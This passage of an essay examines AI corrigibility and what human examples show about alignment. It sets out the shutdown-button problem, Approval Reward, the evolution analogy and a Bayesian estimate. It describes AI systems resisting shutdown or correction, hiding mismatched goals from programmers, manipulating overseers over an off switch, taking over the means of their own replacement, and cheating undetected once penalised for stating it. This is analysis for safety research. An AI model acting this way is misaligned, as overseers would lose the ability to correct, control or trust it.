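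1. tolerate, and preferably help with, attempts to change it or turn it off;
2. not manipulate or deceive its programmers;
3. repair safety measures that break, such as an off switch, or at least report the fault;
4. preserve the programmers' ability to correct it, including in any new systems it builds.

The creators decide what counts as a correction, so a corrigible AI accepts changes that it considers mistakes. Developers would then not have to get its goals right on the first attempt. Nayebi (2026) describes corrigibility as a more neutral target than the whole of human value, which nobody knows how to specify.

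### Are people corrigible?

A good employee seems to meet most of these requirements. She changes her methods when her manager tells her to, reports a broken smoke alarm and trains her own replacement. But her manager corrects only what she does at work, and dismissing her would leave her values intact. She also has reasons to cooperate that have little to do with deference, such as her salary and the reference she will need.

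Parents change what a child cares about, but the child is seldom willing and may argue, hide evidence of misbehavior or appeal to the other parent. Parents succeed largely because they are stronger and know more than the child. AI researchers worry about the opposite case, in which the AI that needs correcting is stronger than the people trying to correct it.

Patients come closer to accepting a change in themselves. Someone who agrees to a general anaesthetic lets other people make her unconscious for a few hours, and someone who takes medicine for an addiction wants to lose a desire. But both expect the treatment to serve something they already want, and both are free to refuse it. Some people with bipolar disorder go further by asking their doctors, while they are well, to treat them during a later episode even if they object at the time. This is an example of a mind arranging for its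 own correction. However, the patient may still resist when the episode comes, and the arrangement then depends on other people being able to carry it out.

A pill that would make you want to murder people is a harder test. *“Intelligent” (Usually) Implies “Incorrigible”*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, introduces the pill with an old joke about a man who is glad he doesn't like spinach, because if he liked it he would eat it, and he can't bear the stuff. The joke works because he wouldn't mind eating spinach if he liked it. With the pill, knowing that you would enjoy the murders afterwards is no comfort, because you object to the murders themselves rather than to how you would feel about them. Most people would refuse the pill and fight anyone who tried to force it on them.

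People will let others change their habits, cravings and many of their opinions, but usually not their deepest values. This shows that partial corrigibility is possible. It doesn't show that full corrigibility is possible, where a mind accepts any change its overseers choose, because hardly anyone is like that, and we would worry about a person who was. But the lack of a human example doesn't show that it's impossible, just as the lack of a bird that could carry a man didn't rule out aeroplanes.

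### Why an agent with a goal resists

Researchers at MIRI think that corrigibility is unnatural for a consequentialist agent, meaning a system that picks its actions by searching for whatever brings about the future it wants. *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important*, which reprints several of the book's supplements, uses an AI that wants the world to contain as many titanium cubes as possible. The reasoning runs:

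1. The AI compares its options by how many cubes each will lead to.
2. If its programmers give it another goal, it will stop making cubes, so there will be fewer of them.
3. If they turn it off, there will be fewer cubes too.
4. So it ranks preventing either of these above allowing it, unless prevention costs more cubes than it saves.
5. If it is capable enough to find a way to prevent them, it will use it.

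This holds even if the AI doesn't fear death and isn't attached to its goal. The AI can also know that its programmers meant to give it a different goal, which gives it a reason to hide the difference, because they would correct it if they found out.

An obvious remedy is to make shutting down worth something to the AI when the programmers press a button. Soares and colleagues modelled this with an agent that acts once, sees whether the programmers have pressed the button, and then acts again. It scores its ordinary work if they haven't pressed it, and scores a separate reward for shutting down if they have. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the work is worth 10 points and the programmers have a 50% chance of pressing the button. By giving up 1 point of work, the agent can reassure them, which lowers the chance to 10%, or alarm them, which raises it to 90%. If shutting down is worth *s*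 points, its expected scores are

leave them alone: 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × *s*
reassure them: 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × *s*
alarm them: 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × *s*.

| Points for shutting down | Leave them alone | Reassure them | Alarm them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 8.1 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 10 | 9.1 | 9.9 |
| 20 | 15 | 10.1 | 18.9 |

If the reward for shutting down is low, the agent does best by talking the programmers out of pressing the button, but if it is high, the agent does best by frightening them into pressing it, perhaps by doing something harmful. It leaves them alone only if shutting down is worth roughly as much as the work, which in this example means between 7.75 and 10.25 points, and that balance doesn't last. If a setback reduces the value of its work from 10 points to 6 while shutting down still earns 10, the agent scores 8 by leaving the programmers alone and 9.5 by alarming them.

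Soares and colleagues also considered penalising deception, but objected that the agent would still have a reason to mislead its programmers and would look for a way that the penalty didn't cover. They compared the penalty to adding a refrigerating element to a toaster that burns bread. Making the agent uncertain about its goal doesn't solve the problem either. An AI told to maximise people's inner satisfaction, without knowing what satisfies them, might find out whether opiates or stimulants work better and then resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people.

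MIRI held workshops on the problem with various mathematicians, and none of them found a good solution. *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* concedes that this effort was tiny compared with the work that has gone into string theory, so the failure is weak evidence that no good solution exists. AI has since settled mathematical questions that much larger efforts had failed to settle, but it can help here only once somebody has stated precisely what a solution would be.

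Another, more general reason for calling corrigibility unnatural is that solving hard problems means finding ways around obstacles, and a programmer's veto can be one of them. Training an AI to solve hard problems may therefore also make it better at evading vetoes, unless something in the AI treats vetoes differently from other obstacles.

The argument is convincing about agents that care only about future outcomes, but an AI need not be one. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* replies to Yudkowsky and Soares that developers don't have to build systems with long-term goals that would be safe to pursue to the limit. An AI might care about how it acts now, as a person who keeps an inconvenient promise does. Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, formally defines a corrigible goal and gives a method for turning an ordinary goal into one. Max Harms, who works at MIRI,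 would make corrigibility the AI's only goal, so that nothing else competes with it. Almost nobody had tested this idea by October 2025, according to his interview with Robert Wiblin that month. Current models usually accept correction, though not in every test, and this is weak evidence about systems that could prevent correction.

### Why deference feels natural

The cube-maker's behaviour seems bizarre to most people because they expect anyone who wants to help to stop when asked. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, has described the ordinary view that if we are trying to help some creatures and they really dislike our way of helping, we should try another way. There are exceptions, such as when parents hold a screaming toddler still for a vaccination. But most people take the creatures' dislike as a reason to reconsider, whereas the cube-maker would treat it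 as another obstacle.

Christiano's remark comes up in Byrnes (2025), *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa*. Steven Byrnes studies the brain to learn about AI safety. Like MIRI, he expects future AIs to be ruthless, but he thinks people who hold this view should explain why humans mostly aren't. He finds the usual explanations unsatisfactory, including that humans aren't clever enough to be ruthless, and proposes Approval Reward as his own.

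Byrnes treats Approval Reward as one part of the brain's reward function, alongside pain and hunger. It is strongest when you and another person, say Zoe, are paying attention to each other. You feel good if Zoe seems pleased and bad if she seems displeased, so you come to want her to like you and what you are doing. The signal then spreads to situations where Zoe is absent and you only imagine what she would think. Byrnes suspects this happens thousands of times a day. It would explain why people take pride in following a rule when nobody is watching, and why they shun those who break it.

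Ordinary rewards don't work like this. If you secretly press a reward button whenever your robot follows a rule, Byrnes expects the robot to want you to notice it following the rule, and to cheat when you aren't looking, which is the "don't get caught" lesson again. He thinks the difference is that the brain's reward function responds to the contents of a person's thoughts, whereas almost every reward function in the research literature is what he calls "behaviorist", meaning it responds only to what the system does and what happens as a result.

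A reward that responds to thoughts can also produce wants about wants. You may want sweets and wish you didn't, or dislike homework and wish you liked it. When an agent without Approval Reward wants something, the main effect is that the agent becomes more likely to get it. If the agent values cubes, it also values wanting cubes, and has no reason to wish it wanted anything else. A person can imagine how a desire would look to the people they admire, and this alone makes the desire feel good or shameful. Byrnes thinks the desires people regard as truly their own are, roughly, those that would impress their friends and heroes.

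This would make people unusually open to changes in their values. An agent whose only aim is to cure cancer wants to keep that aim until it succeeds. A person whose friends admire open-mindedness can be proud of having changed their mind, and Approval Reward itself gives them no reason to keep their current desires. Byrnes adds some qualifications, including that someone may also want to impress a particular person next year, an ordinary goal about the future that they do have a reason to preserve. Approval Reward also produces deference, since another person's objection is unpleasant in itself.

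Approval may explain why people who make long-term plans so rarely behave like the cube-maker. Byrnes thinks that someone who saves for three months to buy a car is usually enjoying themselves already, even though they seem to be giving up pleasure now for a benefit later, because they feel proud of the plan and tell their friends how it is going. If he is right, people are poor examples of the agent in MIRI's argument, so their willingness to accept correction doesn't refute it. The argument also doesn't show that every capable mind must resist correction.

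This account also helps explain why you would refuse the murder pill, but the explanation is troubling. You refuse partly because you can't imagine anyone you admire approving, so someone who admired killers might be tempted. People have followed friends they admired into murderous movements. Approval Reward makes a mind correctable by whoever it admires, which is safe only if it admires the right people.

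Byrnes does not expect Approval Reward in AI by default. A reinforcement learning agent will have it only if programmers write it into the reward function, which they don't know how to do. Their AI also would not grow up in a human body, at human speed, among humans. Agents that simply maximise a fixed measure of how good the future is cannot have it. Language models are a separate case because they learn from people who have it, and Byrnes takes no side on whether their version would last.

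He leaves them aside because he doubts they will lead to general intelligence, and thinks imitation can't take a system far beyond what people already know. But the training of 2026 models includes a great deal of reinforcement learning as well as imitation, and reinforcement learning is the kind of training that worries him.

He is not confident that Approval Reward would make an AI safe. One reader of his post described no longer imagining the approval of real people and instead imagining that of a fictional character they chose. The reader now feels proud of doing selfish things, which almost never happened before, and says that the deaths of loved ones have hardly affected them since. This is one anonymous report, but an AI that can edit its own thoughts could make the same substitution much more thoroughly.

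### How much the neuroscience supports

Byrnes set out the proposed brain circuit in *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, a 2024 essay that he has since released as a preprint. The circuit has to make the parts of the brain that hold innate drives respond when Zoe is pleased. But everything a person knows about Zoe is learned, and those parts can't read what the learning parts have stored.

He suggests that the brain has innate detectors for other people's faces, voices and movements. When one responds, the brain stops attending to its own bodily feelings for a fraction of a second, so any feeling that registers in that time must belong to the other person. The circuit then makes that person's pleasure feel good if they count as a friend, and bad if they count as an enemy. The effect is stronger when the encounter seems important, so a boss's mood affects you more than a neighbour's.

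The same circuit would produce both compassion and the wish for approval. The detectors respond most strongly when someone looks you in the eye or calls your name, and that person is usually thinking about you at the time. So you learn to want Zoe to feel good about you, not only to want her to feel good in general.

This is ingenious, and some of it rests on established work about how animals react to threats and to one another. But Byrnes calls the specific social circuits "much more new and speculative". He doesn't know where the cells that distinguish friends from enemies are, though he guesses they are somewhere in the hypothalamus, a small region deep in the brain. In experiments, rats will free a trapped companion, but only if they are friendly towards it. He admits that his circuit isn't needed to explain such results, since a rat might simply find another rat's happy squeak rewarding.

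The theory is also still changing. In June 2026 Byrnes added a note to an older post on social feelings, *Valence & Liking / Admiring*, saying that very little of it still seemed worth reading. *Internalized Norms and Intrinsic Motivations*, in Emotion Researcher, describes a rival account, in which people have psychological mechanisms dedicated to learning rules, keeping them and punishing those who break them. If that is right, an engineer who copied only the wish for approval would miss part of what makes people follow rules.

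The behaviour is much better established than the neural circuit behind it. People feel ashamed of things nobody saw, and they sometimes welcome a change in their own values. So a mind can plan years ahead and still do both, however that circuit works. Whether engineers can build such a mind depends much more on the circuit's details, which Byrnes has only sketched.

### Does good behaviour survive power?

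Most evidence of human decency comes from people who need one another. The range claim, that a trait will persist in systems far more powerful than humans, requires evidence about people who do not depend on others.

Until late 2002, diplomats posted to the United Nations in New York could ignore parking tickets because they had immunity. The economists Raymond Fisman and Edward Miguel found that Kuwait's diplomats each ran up about 250 unpaid violations a year, while Norway's and Sweden's had none. When the city gained the power to take away offenders' diplomatic number plates, violations fell by about 98%. Enforcement clearly mattered, but the Norwegians and Swedes had behaved well without it. Parking is a small temptation, so this shows only that some people keep minor rules when they could safely break them.

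People have a worse record with larger powers. In 2015 Samuel Bendahan and his colleagues let volunteers decide how to divide real money between themselves and their followers. Those with more followers and more freedom of choice were more likely to enrich themselves at the group's expense. Volunteers who scored high on honesty behaved better at first, but power made them behave worse too.

A single good example would still prove that restraint is possible, and George Washington is the usual choice. He gave up command of a victorious army in 1783 and the presidency in 1797, when few people could have forced him to do either. But he gave that power back to men he regarded as his equals. Throughout those years he also held more than a hundred people in slavery, who had no power over him, and he did not free them until he wrote his will.

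Animals have even less power. Some owners spend thousands on an operation for a dog, so people can care about a much weaker creature that can do little for them. But people also kill about 80 billion land animals a year for food, most of them chickens from intensive farms, and pigs are probably as intelligent as dogs. Vegans extend their concern further, but they are a small minority, so they are poor evidence that a more powerful AI would care about us by default.

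In reply to such evidence, Quintin Pope points out that the aerodynamics of birds scaled up to machines far stronger than any bird. This shows that a mechanism can work far beyond its natural examples, but not every mechanism does. Lilienthal's method of balancing a glider by shifting his weight became less adequate as gliders grew, whereas the Wrights' method of twisting the wings did not.

If Byrnes's sketch is correct, Approval Reward looks more like Lilienthal's method, because it seems to weaken as a person gains power. Other people's feelings affect you more when more seems to depend on the encounter, and someone with enough power depends on nobody. Powerful people can also choose their company, and many surround themselves with people who approve of whatever they do. An engineer might avoid both problems by fixing the strength of the signal and deciding whose approval counts, which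 is a reason to hope that a modified version would scale.

### Norms and institutions

*Alignment is social*, a talk at a leading machine learning conference in 2025, argued that societies make self-interested people considerate through shared norms, not by giving them the same innate preferences. In its account, people decide together, through custom, argument and law, which behaviour is acceptable, and then adjust their conduct to match. The talk therefore proposed AI agents that can recognise and follow a community's norms, and juries of ordinary people to oversee what models do.

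The diplomats fit this view because a new rule changed how they parked, even though being posted to New York had not changed their brains. But institutions work partly because people can follow what other people are doing, and they can't follow fast AI systems nearly as well. Voudouris and colleagues want to strengthen human supervision and list its limits. People have little attention to spare and often lack the expertise to check an answer. They also disagree about values, make biased judgements and are bad at working out what would have happened otherwise.

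Byrnes accepts that institutions matter but thinks that they rest on Approval Reward. Someone who trusts nobody can buy a house alarm, but then has to trust the alarm company and whoever vouches for it. Institutions likewise depend on the people who count the votes and the soldiers who guard the weapons, and he points out that a good constitution doesn't quickly fix a corrupt country. He thinks institutions work in practice because, by his rough estimate, 99% of people want to follow norms and will take trouble to punish the rest. He expects none of the AIs he has in mind to want this.

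That last example is also a reason not to rely on Approval Reward, because people in corrupt countries presumably have as much of it as the Swiss. The drive makes people follow the norms around them, but a society still has to develop good norms. The two accounts therefore complement each other. They disagree mainly about whether institutions could restrain AIs that don't care about norms at all. Courts and police can deal with a few people like that, but no society has tried to govern a population made up mostly of them.

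The comparison with employees fails at the same point. A firm can survive a dishonest clerk because the owners can dismiss the clerk and hire another. In an interview with AXRP (2021), Christiano imagined delegating the world's work to 100 billion AI employees. If that went badly, he said, they might not just embezzle a little money but take over the means by which their employers would have replaced them. Almost everyone doing the world's work would then oppose a change. Human employees therefore show only that delegation can be safe while the employer keeps the power to end it.

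### A mother and her baby

At a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, Geoffrey Hinton suggested a human example that seems to address the problem of power directly. He said the only model we have of a more intelligent thing being controlled by a less intelligent one is a mother and her baby. He proposed giving AI something like maternal instincts, though he did not know how.

Motherhood shows that a mind can have great power over another without abusing it. A mother has almost total power over her baby, often with nobody watching, and the baby can offer her only its company. Most mothers use that power for the baby's benefit, at great personal sacrifice. Adoptive parents do the same for children who share none of their recent ancestry, so parental feeling can extend to a creature that evolution did not select them to protect. That might give an AI designer some encouragement.

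The example of maternal care is also easy to overstretch. Evolution favoured mothers who looked after their babies because the babies carried their genes, and it prepared them through pregnancy, hormones and a strong response to crying. Nothing comparable has shaped an AI, so the example doesn't support the default claim. The instinct is also selective. A devoted mother doesn't feel the same about every baby, and some mothers neglect or kill their own, particularly when they are desperate.

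Hinton's comparison is weakest in its claim that a baby controls its mother. A crying baby can get her out of bed, but it can't change her values or overrule her about a vaccination. She does what she thinks is good for it. In Byrnes's terms, she wants the baby to feel good, which is compassion, more than she wants it to approve of her. An AI like her would care for us without being corrigible, and if it were wrong about what was good for us, we couldn't overrule it.

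Babies also grow up, and good parents gradually hand over control to them. A grown child can tell its parents where they went wrong. Hinton's proposal has no obvious equivalent, since the AI would keep getting more capable while we stayed roughly as we are. Fei-Fei Li, who led the creation of ImageNet, objected at the same conference that people should never have to give up their dignity and agency. Mothers show that a powerful mind can be kind to a helpless one, but a baby has very little say in how it lives.

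### Humans aligned with ants

A baby belongs to the same species as its mother. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer considers a case without that advantage. He assumes that ants have somehow made humans serve them, and asks whether any version of this would satisfy the ants by their own standards. He writes seven short memoirs from the perspective of humans in this position.

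| What the humans do | What happens |
|---|---|
| Carry out tasks the ants understand, such as building bridges and spearing anteaters | A disease destroys colonies and nobody investigates |
| Seek the satisfaction of killing anteaters near a colony | They farm anteaters and release them beside colonies in order to kill them |
| Study the world in their spare time but act as before | They identify the fungus responsible and do nothing about it |
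| Only give the ants information | They can point out food but can't explain infection |
| Act on their science, but only in ways the ants would recognise | They lead infected ants away but may not use an antifungal drug |
| Protect the ants without altering the ant hill | They fill other planets with laboratories for the ants' safety, and the ants can never leave Earth |
| Do what the ants would want if they understood everything | A council decides that some ants should travel at close to the speed of light |

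Conitzer concludes that none of these is completely satisfactory. Tight restrictions prevent the anteater farms but also rule out the drug that would have saved the colonies. If the restrictions are loose, the humans have to decide what ants should want in matters that ants can't conceive of.

This is a thought experiment, not an existence proof, since no human has ever served ants in this way. Conitzer sets aside whether such alignment is feasible and asks whether anyone should want it. His answer still matters for the range claim, because even if kindness and deference survived any increase in power, the weaker side would have to know what to ask for and notice when something had gone wrong. The ants could not have corrected the humans who farmed anteaters, because they did not know the farms existed.

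Unlike ants, people can often judge a result without understanding how it was achieved. Most patients couldn't explain how an antifungal drug works, but they can tell whether the rash has gone and ask another doctor if it hasn't. An ant that could judge results this way might reasonably let the humans use the drug. This ability won't help with choices whose results are as unfamiliar as the methods, such as the voyage near the speed of light.

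Conitzer suspects that most alignment researchers have a more modest machine in mind, perhaps one that is far faster or better at engineering than people but whose actions people could still understand with effort. He thinks such machines could be dangerous enough to justify the research. Their relationship to people is more usefully compared to a doctor's with a patient than to a human's with an ant, provided that the patient can still refuse treatment.

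## Humans as evidence that training can go wrong

Pessimists about AI point to human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who left descendants, yet it produced people who use contraception. An optimizer, or process that searches for whatever scores well on some measure, can therefore produce a mind that pursues something other than that measure.

The measure here is inclusive genetic fitness, which is roughly how many copies of its genes an organism gets into later generations, through its own offspring and through the relatives it helps. A niece carries on average half as many of your genes as a child does, so helping your sister raise two extra daughters counts as much as having one child. Almost nobody plans their life by this measure. In an early essay, *Thou Art Godshatter*, Yudkowsky points out that sex is pleasurable even when it can't lead to a baby.

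The existence argument from humans is sound, because people are general intelligences shaped by natural selection, and most of them don't care how common their genes become. But it doesn't establish whether an AI will also end up with unintended goals unless someone prevents it, and the people who use the example have become steadily more confident that it will.

### From "can" to "will"

The most cautious version of this argument comes from Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They call the selecting process a base optimizer, and if it produces a system that itself searches for ways to reach a goal, they call that system a mesa-optimizer. In their comparison, natural selection is a base optimizer, and a human brain is a mesa-optimizer because it makes plans. They say in a footnote that they don't expect the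 comparison to survive intense scrutiny, and call it "to some extent, an existence proof".

Hubinger and colleagues argue separately that such failures are likely in machines. Suppose every door in a set of training mazes is red, and an agent earns reward for reaching doors. It may learn to look for doors or for red things, and nobody can tell which until it meets a blue door. Many goals fit the training equally well and only one is intended, so Hubinger and colleagues expect most mesa-optimizers that do well in such training to have a wrong goal. This is a claim about what happens by default, but it rests on the ambiguity of the training data and would be just as strong without the human example.

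They also think that stand-in goals save effort. A child watches where it is going because it dislikes pain. If it cared only about spreading its genes, it would first have to work out that a stubbed toe slightly lowers its chance of reproducing twenty years later.

Yudkowsky went further in MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022), a long list of reasons to expect disaster. He wrote that training on an exact target failed to produce a mind with that target in "the only case we know about", and that there seem to be "deep theoretical reasons to expect it to happen again". The human example supports the first claim, but the second has to rest on the theory. Yudkowsky thinks people could probably build a safe superintelligence in six months if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future, so his pessimism is about how hard a safe design is to find and what training produces by default.

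In their 2025 book, Yudkowsky and Soares say that a mature AI's preferences are "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own, no matter how it was trained". This is a stronger claim than saying that misalignment is the default outcome, which developers could prevent by training the AI differently. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complain that the chapter making this argument offers almost no research on real AI systems. The chapter has a dialogue of about 800 words between two aliens watching the Earth, and more than 1,400 words about an invented company.

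In *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, Hanson (2025) paraphrases the core claim of Yudkowsky and Soares's book as saying that knowing how selection or training shaped a mind tells you little about what it will want in other conditions. He hints in his title at the objection that this proves too much, since our descendants will also grow up in conditions unlike ours. Yudkowsky and Soares could answer that our descendants will inherit brains like ours. But people's drives have also lasted through large changes in how they live. For example, parents in cities love their children, as parents in hunting bands presumably did. Humans are therefore evidence that an optimizer can fail to instil its overall target but can still instil narrower drives that last.

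### What natural selection was able to shape

Quintin Pope thinks we can learn almost nothing about training an AI from the comparison with evolution. Natural selection works on the genome, which sets up a brain's learning process and its built-in rewards. It can't directly adjust what a particular brain has learned, whereas gradient descent adjusts the network that produces the behaviour. Pope compares shaping behaviour through the genome to trying to land a plane at a certain airport when you can control only the shape of the fuselage at take-off.

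He also objects to describing the Stone Age as training and modern life as the test. A person born today never lived in the Stone Age. The proper machine-learning parallel is to train two copies of the same untrained network on different data, and nobody would be surprised if they behaved differently. People worry that a single AI system, once trained, will behave differently when its circumstances change.

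Soares uses "sharp left turn" to mean a sudden leap in an AI's abilities after which it no longer behaves well. Humans are the usual precedent. Pope explains the human leap differently in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*. For most of evolutionary history, almost everything an animal learned was lost when it died. Human abilities grew very quickly once people began to pass on what they knew, because this avoided that loss. Developers put most of their computing power into one large model whose learning accumulates, so they have no such loss to overcome.

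Hubinger and colleagues noticed part of this difference in 2019. They described DNA as a funnel through which natural selection has to specify a brain. They added that early humans could not have inferred the existence of DNA from what they saw, so a human who cared about genetic fitness would have needed a built-in model of DNA. This explains quite well why selection produced creatures that care about food and pain instead.

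Yudkowsky expected this reply. *AGI Ruin* describes critics who say that gradient descent has "less of an information bottleneck" and who then set aside the one observed case in which an optimizer produced a general intelligence. He is right that a difference between two processes doesn't by itself make the second one safe. But this difference is in the part of the process that seems to have caused the failure, so it should make us less confident that the failure will recur.

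A better reply is that modern people understand genetic fitness and still don't pursue it. Pope can answer that people learned about genes long after selection had shaped their drives, so selection had no chance to connect the two, whereas developers can reward a model that already has the relevant ideas. Developers do have that chance, but they may still fail to make the right connection.

Models that reason at length before answering bear only a limited resemblance to humans shaped by evolution. Some readers have wondered whether these models revive the comparison, since each stretch of reasoning is a little like a short life within a longer process of selection. But developers can reward or penalise particular steps in the reasoning, and the trained network persists from one problem to the next, whereas nothing a person thinks during their life is written into their children's genes.

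### Learning within one lifetime

If evolution is a poor comparison, the obvious alternative is how a person learns from pleasure, pain and prediction. Alex Turner, who writes as TurnTrout, argues that this is much closer to how developers train an AI. He accepts that brains differ from AI systems, but thinks nearly every difference that weakens this comparison weakens the comparison with evolution more.

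This doesn't by itself justify optimism. Turner disputes Yudkowsky's phrase "the only case we know about" because human values also depart from the brain's own reward system, and have done so in billions of people. Many people refuse heroin although they believe it would feel wonderful. Parents want their children to flourish even after the parents have died and can no longer receive any reward. If training succeeds only when a learner ends up caring about its reward signal, it has failed in nearly everyone.

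But Turner doesn't think developers should want a mind that cares about reward. A trainer teaching a dog to stand on its hind legs may first give it a treat for lifting its front paws. The trainer has no interest in lifted paws and uses the treat to shape what the dog does next. On this view, a gap between values and reward is harmless or even desirable if the values are good, so we can't count human departures from reward as failures or successes until we say what the trainer wanted.

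Barnett and colleagues draw a more optimistic conclusion from the same comparison. They say that someone raised in a culture where everyone thinks it immoral to lend money at interest will very probably think so too, and so "you do get what you train for". This is plausible as a claim about stated opinions, but people don't always act on what they were taught. The medieval Church condemned lending at interest, and Italian bankers who had grown up with that teaching disguised their interest as currency exchange fees. The example also relies on whatever lets human children absorb their elders' morals, and nobody has shown that an AI has the same ability.

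### Ice cream under both comparisons

Yudkowsky and Soares's favourite illustration is ice cream. According to SuperSummary's study guide to their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, natural selection gave people a taste for sugar, fat and salt because these were associated with energy. Yet people often prefer ice cream to bear fat with honey and salt, which contains more energy, and some choose the sweetener sucralose, which provides none. Someone looking at our ancestors could not easily have predicted these preferences.

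The two comparisons give different accounts of what went wrong, or whether anything did.

| | Natural selection as the trainer | The brain's reward as the trainer |
|---|---|---|
| What shapes the person | Which ancestors left descendants | Which foods were enjoyable to eat |
| What it favours | Reproduction | Eating more of those foods |
| Where ice cream comes in | Long after the shaping | During the shaping |
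| Result | A taste that may not help reproduction | A taste for what was enjoyable |
| Warning for developers | A goal may fail in new conditions | Be careful what you reward |

On Pope's account, a child eats ice cream, enjoys it and wants more. That is how reward normally works, and developers can avoid the problem by not rewarding bad behaviour. A real failure of generalization would look more like a child who enjoys licking cold things and so licks a metal post in winter.

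Pope's remedy assumes that developers recognise bad behaviour when they reward it. Developers often use a second model to predict which answers people would approve of, and Pope concedes that they may not know exactly what that model rewards. If it gives high scores to behaviour nobody thought of, training will strengthen that behaviour, just as our taste buds reward us for eating a dessert that none of our ancestors encountered. The developer can still correct the mistake after noticing it. The developer is in much the same position as evolution if the AI keeps learning in the world from a fixed reward function, but not if the model's connections stop changing after training.

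The book's version has a problem even if evolution is the right comparison, because it shifts the goal from reproduction to calories. *If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, a semi-outsider review* points out that selection favoured reproduction and that calories were only a means to it. Where food is plentiful, a strong taste for rich food leads to obesity, which harms health and fertility. Someone who replaces sugar with sucralose may therefore move slightly closer to what selection favoured.

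Dynomight, in *Indirect lessons from human alignment*, suggests asking separately how well evolution broke reproduction down into simpler goals and how well it got people to pursue those goals. People pursue sweet and fatty food very reliably, so evolution did well at getting them to pursue that goal, but the link between such food and reproduction weakened. Similarly, people still want sex as much as ever, but with contraception it no longer has to produce children.

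### Could developers catch the mistake?

Natural selection has no foresight, so it could not prepare for the arrival of contraception. Developers, by contrast, can test a model, find faults and retrain it. Barnett and colleagues credit this process with making OpenAI's models far more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5, and they compare it with how cars and aeroplanes became safer.

Animal breeding is a closer parallel to this than natural selection, because breeders choose both the surroundings and the parents. They turned wolves into dogs, most of which live peacefully with people. They also bred bulldogs for flat faces and got dogs that struggle to breathe. Breeders can see the results and change course, although some haven't. But no breed of dog has been clever enough to hide its faults from a breeder or strong enough to overrule one, so dogs provide no evidence about the range claim.

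Yudkowsky and Soares reply that engineers can correct an AI only while it is too weak to resist, and that their corrections must keep working once it is strong enough to kill everyone. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky uses human history to show how late a failure can appear. People went on reproducing through the beginnings of farming, and technology, including contraception, broke the link between following their drives and passing on their genes only near the end of their rise.

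Barnett and colleagues answer that there will be no sharp line between AIs that are easy to shut down and AIs that could take over. Microsoft is hard to shut down but could not conquer the world, and they expect AIs to pass through a similar middle range in which people can still watch for problems. This is a good reason to expect useful warnings, but people may not see them. When OpenAI penalised a model for stating its plans to cheat, the model went on cheating without stating them.

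A developer's ability to read every number in a network doesn't yet make up for this. AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* relays the book's point that engineers know even less about how those numbers produce behaviour than biologists know about DNA.

### Did evolution succeed after all?

Jacob Cannell accepts the comparison with evolution but thinks it supports the opposite conclusion. In *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, he argues that we should judge evolution by its results. There are more than eight billion people and only a few hundred thousand chimpanzees, so humans have more than ten thousand times as many gene copies as a typical great ape species. He adds that if intelligence usually led a species to stop reproducing, we should find the ruins of earlier civilisations that died out this way.

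The absence of such ruins is weak evidence, because we have no sign that any other species got far enough to build a city. And if humans had died out, nobody would be here to observe it, a selection effect that Cannell himself mentions.

His critics' main objection is that selection doesn't favour large populations. It favours genes that become more common relative to their rivals, even if the whole species suffers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that women need to have 2 children on average to keep a population steady, and that they do. A new gene gives its carriers 0.2 more children than other women have, but as it spreads it lowers everyone's average, by 0.5 once all women carry it. Carriers do better than non-carriers at every stage, so the gene takes over, and the average ends at

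2.0 + 0.2 − 0.5 = 1.7.

A gene can become more common even as the population shrinks, so the test is whether each person does what would make their own genes more common, not whether there are eight billion people. Most people don't try to do this. A healthy man could have dozens of extra children by donating to sperm banks, but very few men donate for that reason.

Cannell replies that the exact measure doesn't matter because humans are not a failure by any sensible one. He notes that some people do consciously aim to reproduce, such as noble families concerned with their bloodlines and believers who take "be fruitful and multiply" literally. If contraception reduced births too far, he argues, the genes and customs of such people would spread. This is probably true over many generations, but the world average has fallen from about five children per woman in the 1960s to a little over two,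 so the correction is much slower than the decline.

Both sides have a point because natural selection doesn't intend anything. As Dynomight says, talking about what evolution "tried" to do is a kind of shorthand for some genes getting copied more than others. Developers do have intentions, and an AI that served its developers the way people have served their genes might satisfy nobody. It would do much of what the developers wanted for a long time, but as a side effect of wanting something else.

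### What one failure can tell you

Suppose we set all these objections aside and count humans as one clear failure. Let θ be the chance that an optimizer which produces a general intelligence gives it the wrong goals. Someone with no idea what θ is might start from a uniform prior, which treats every value between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After *f* failures in *n* cases, the chance that the next case fails is then

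(*f* + 1) / (*n* + 2).

| Cases counted | Chance that the next one fails |
|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| Humans, as a failure | 67% |
| Humans and today's AI models, both as failures | 75% |
| Humans as a failure, today's AI models as a success | 50% |
| 98 failures and no successes | 99% |

A single failure raises the estimate of θ from a half to two-thirds. That is far from showing that success is "vanishingly unlikely", because the probability that θ is above 0.99 rises only from 1% to about 2%.

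The middle rows matter because humans may no longer be the only case of general intelligence. When Yudkowsky wrote his list in 2022, gradient descent had not produced anything close to one. The models of 2026 prove famous theorems and do many kinds of office work. People disagree about whether training gave these models the intended goals, since the models usually do what their users want but sometimes cheat.

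All these figures assume that the cases are representative, so that evolution's failure rate is also the failure rate of AI training. If you give that assumption a probability of only 30%, and otherwise learn nothing from humans, the chance of failure is

0.3 × 67% + 0.7 × 50% = 55%,

which is hardly different from where you started.

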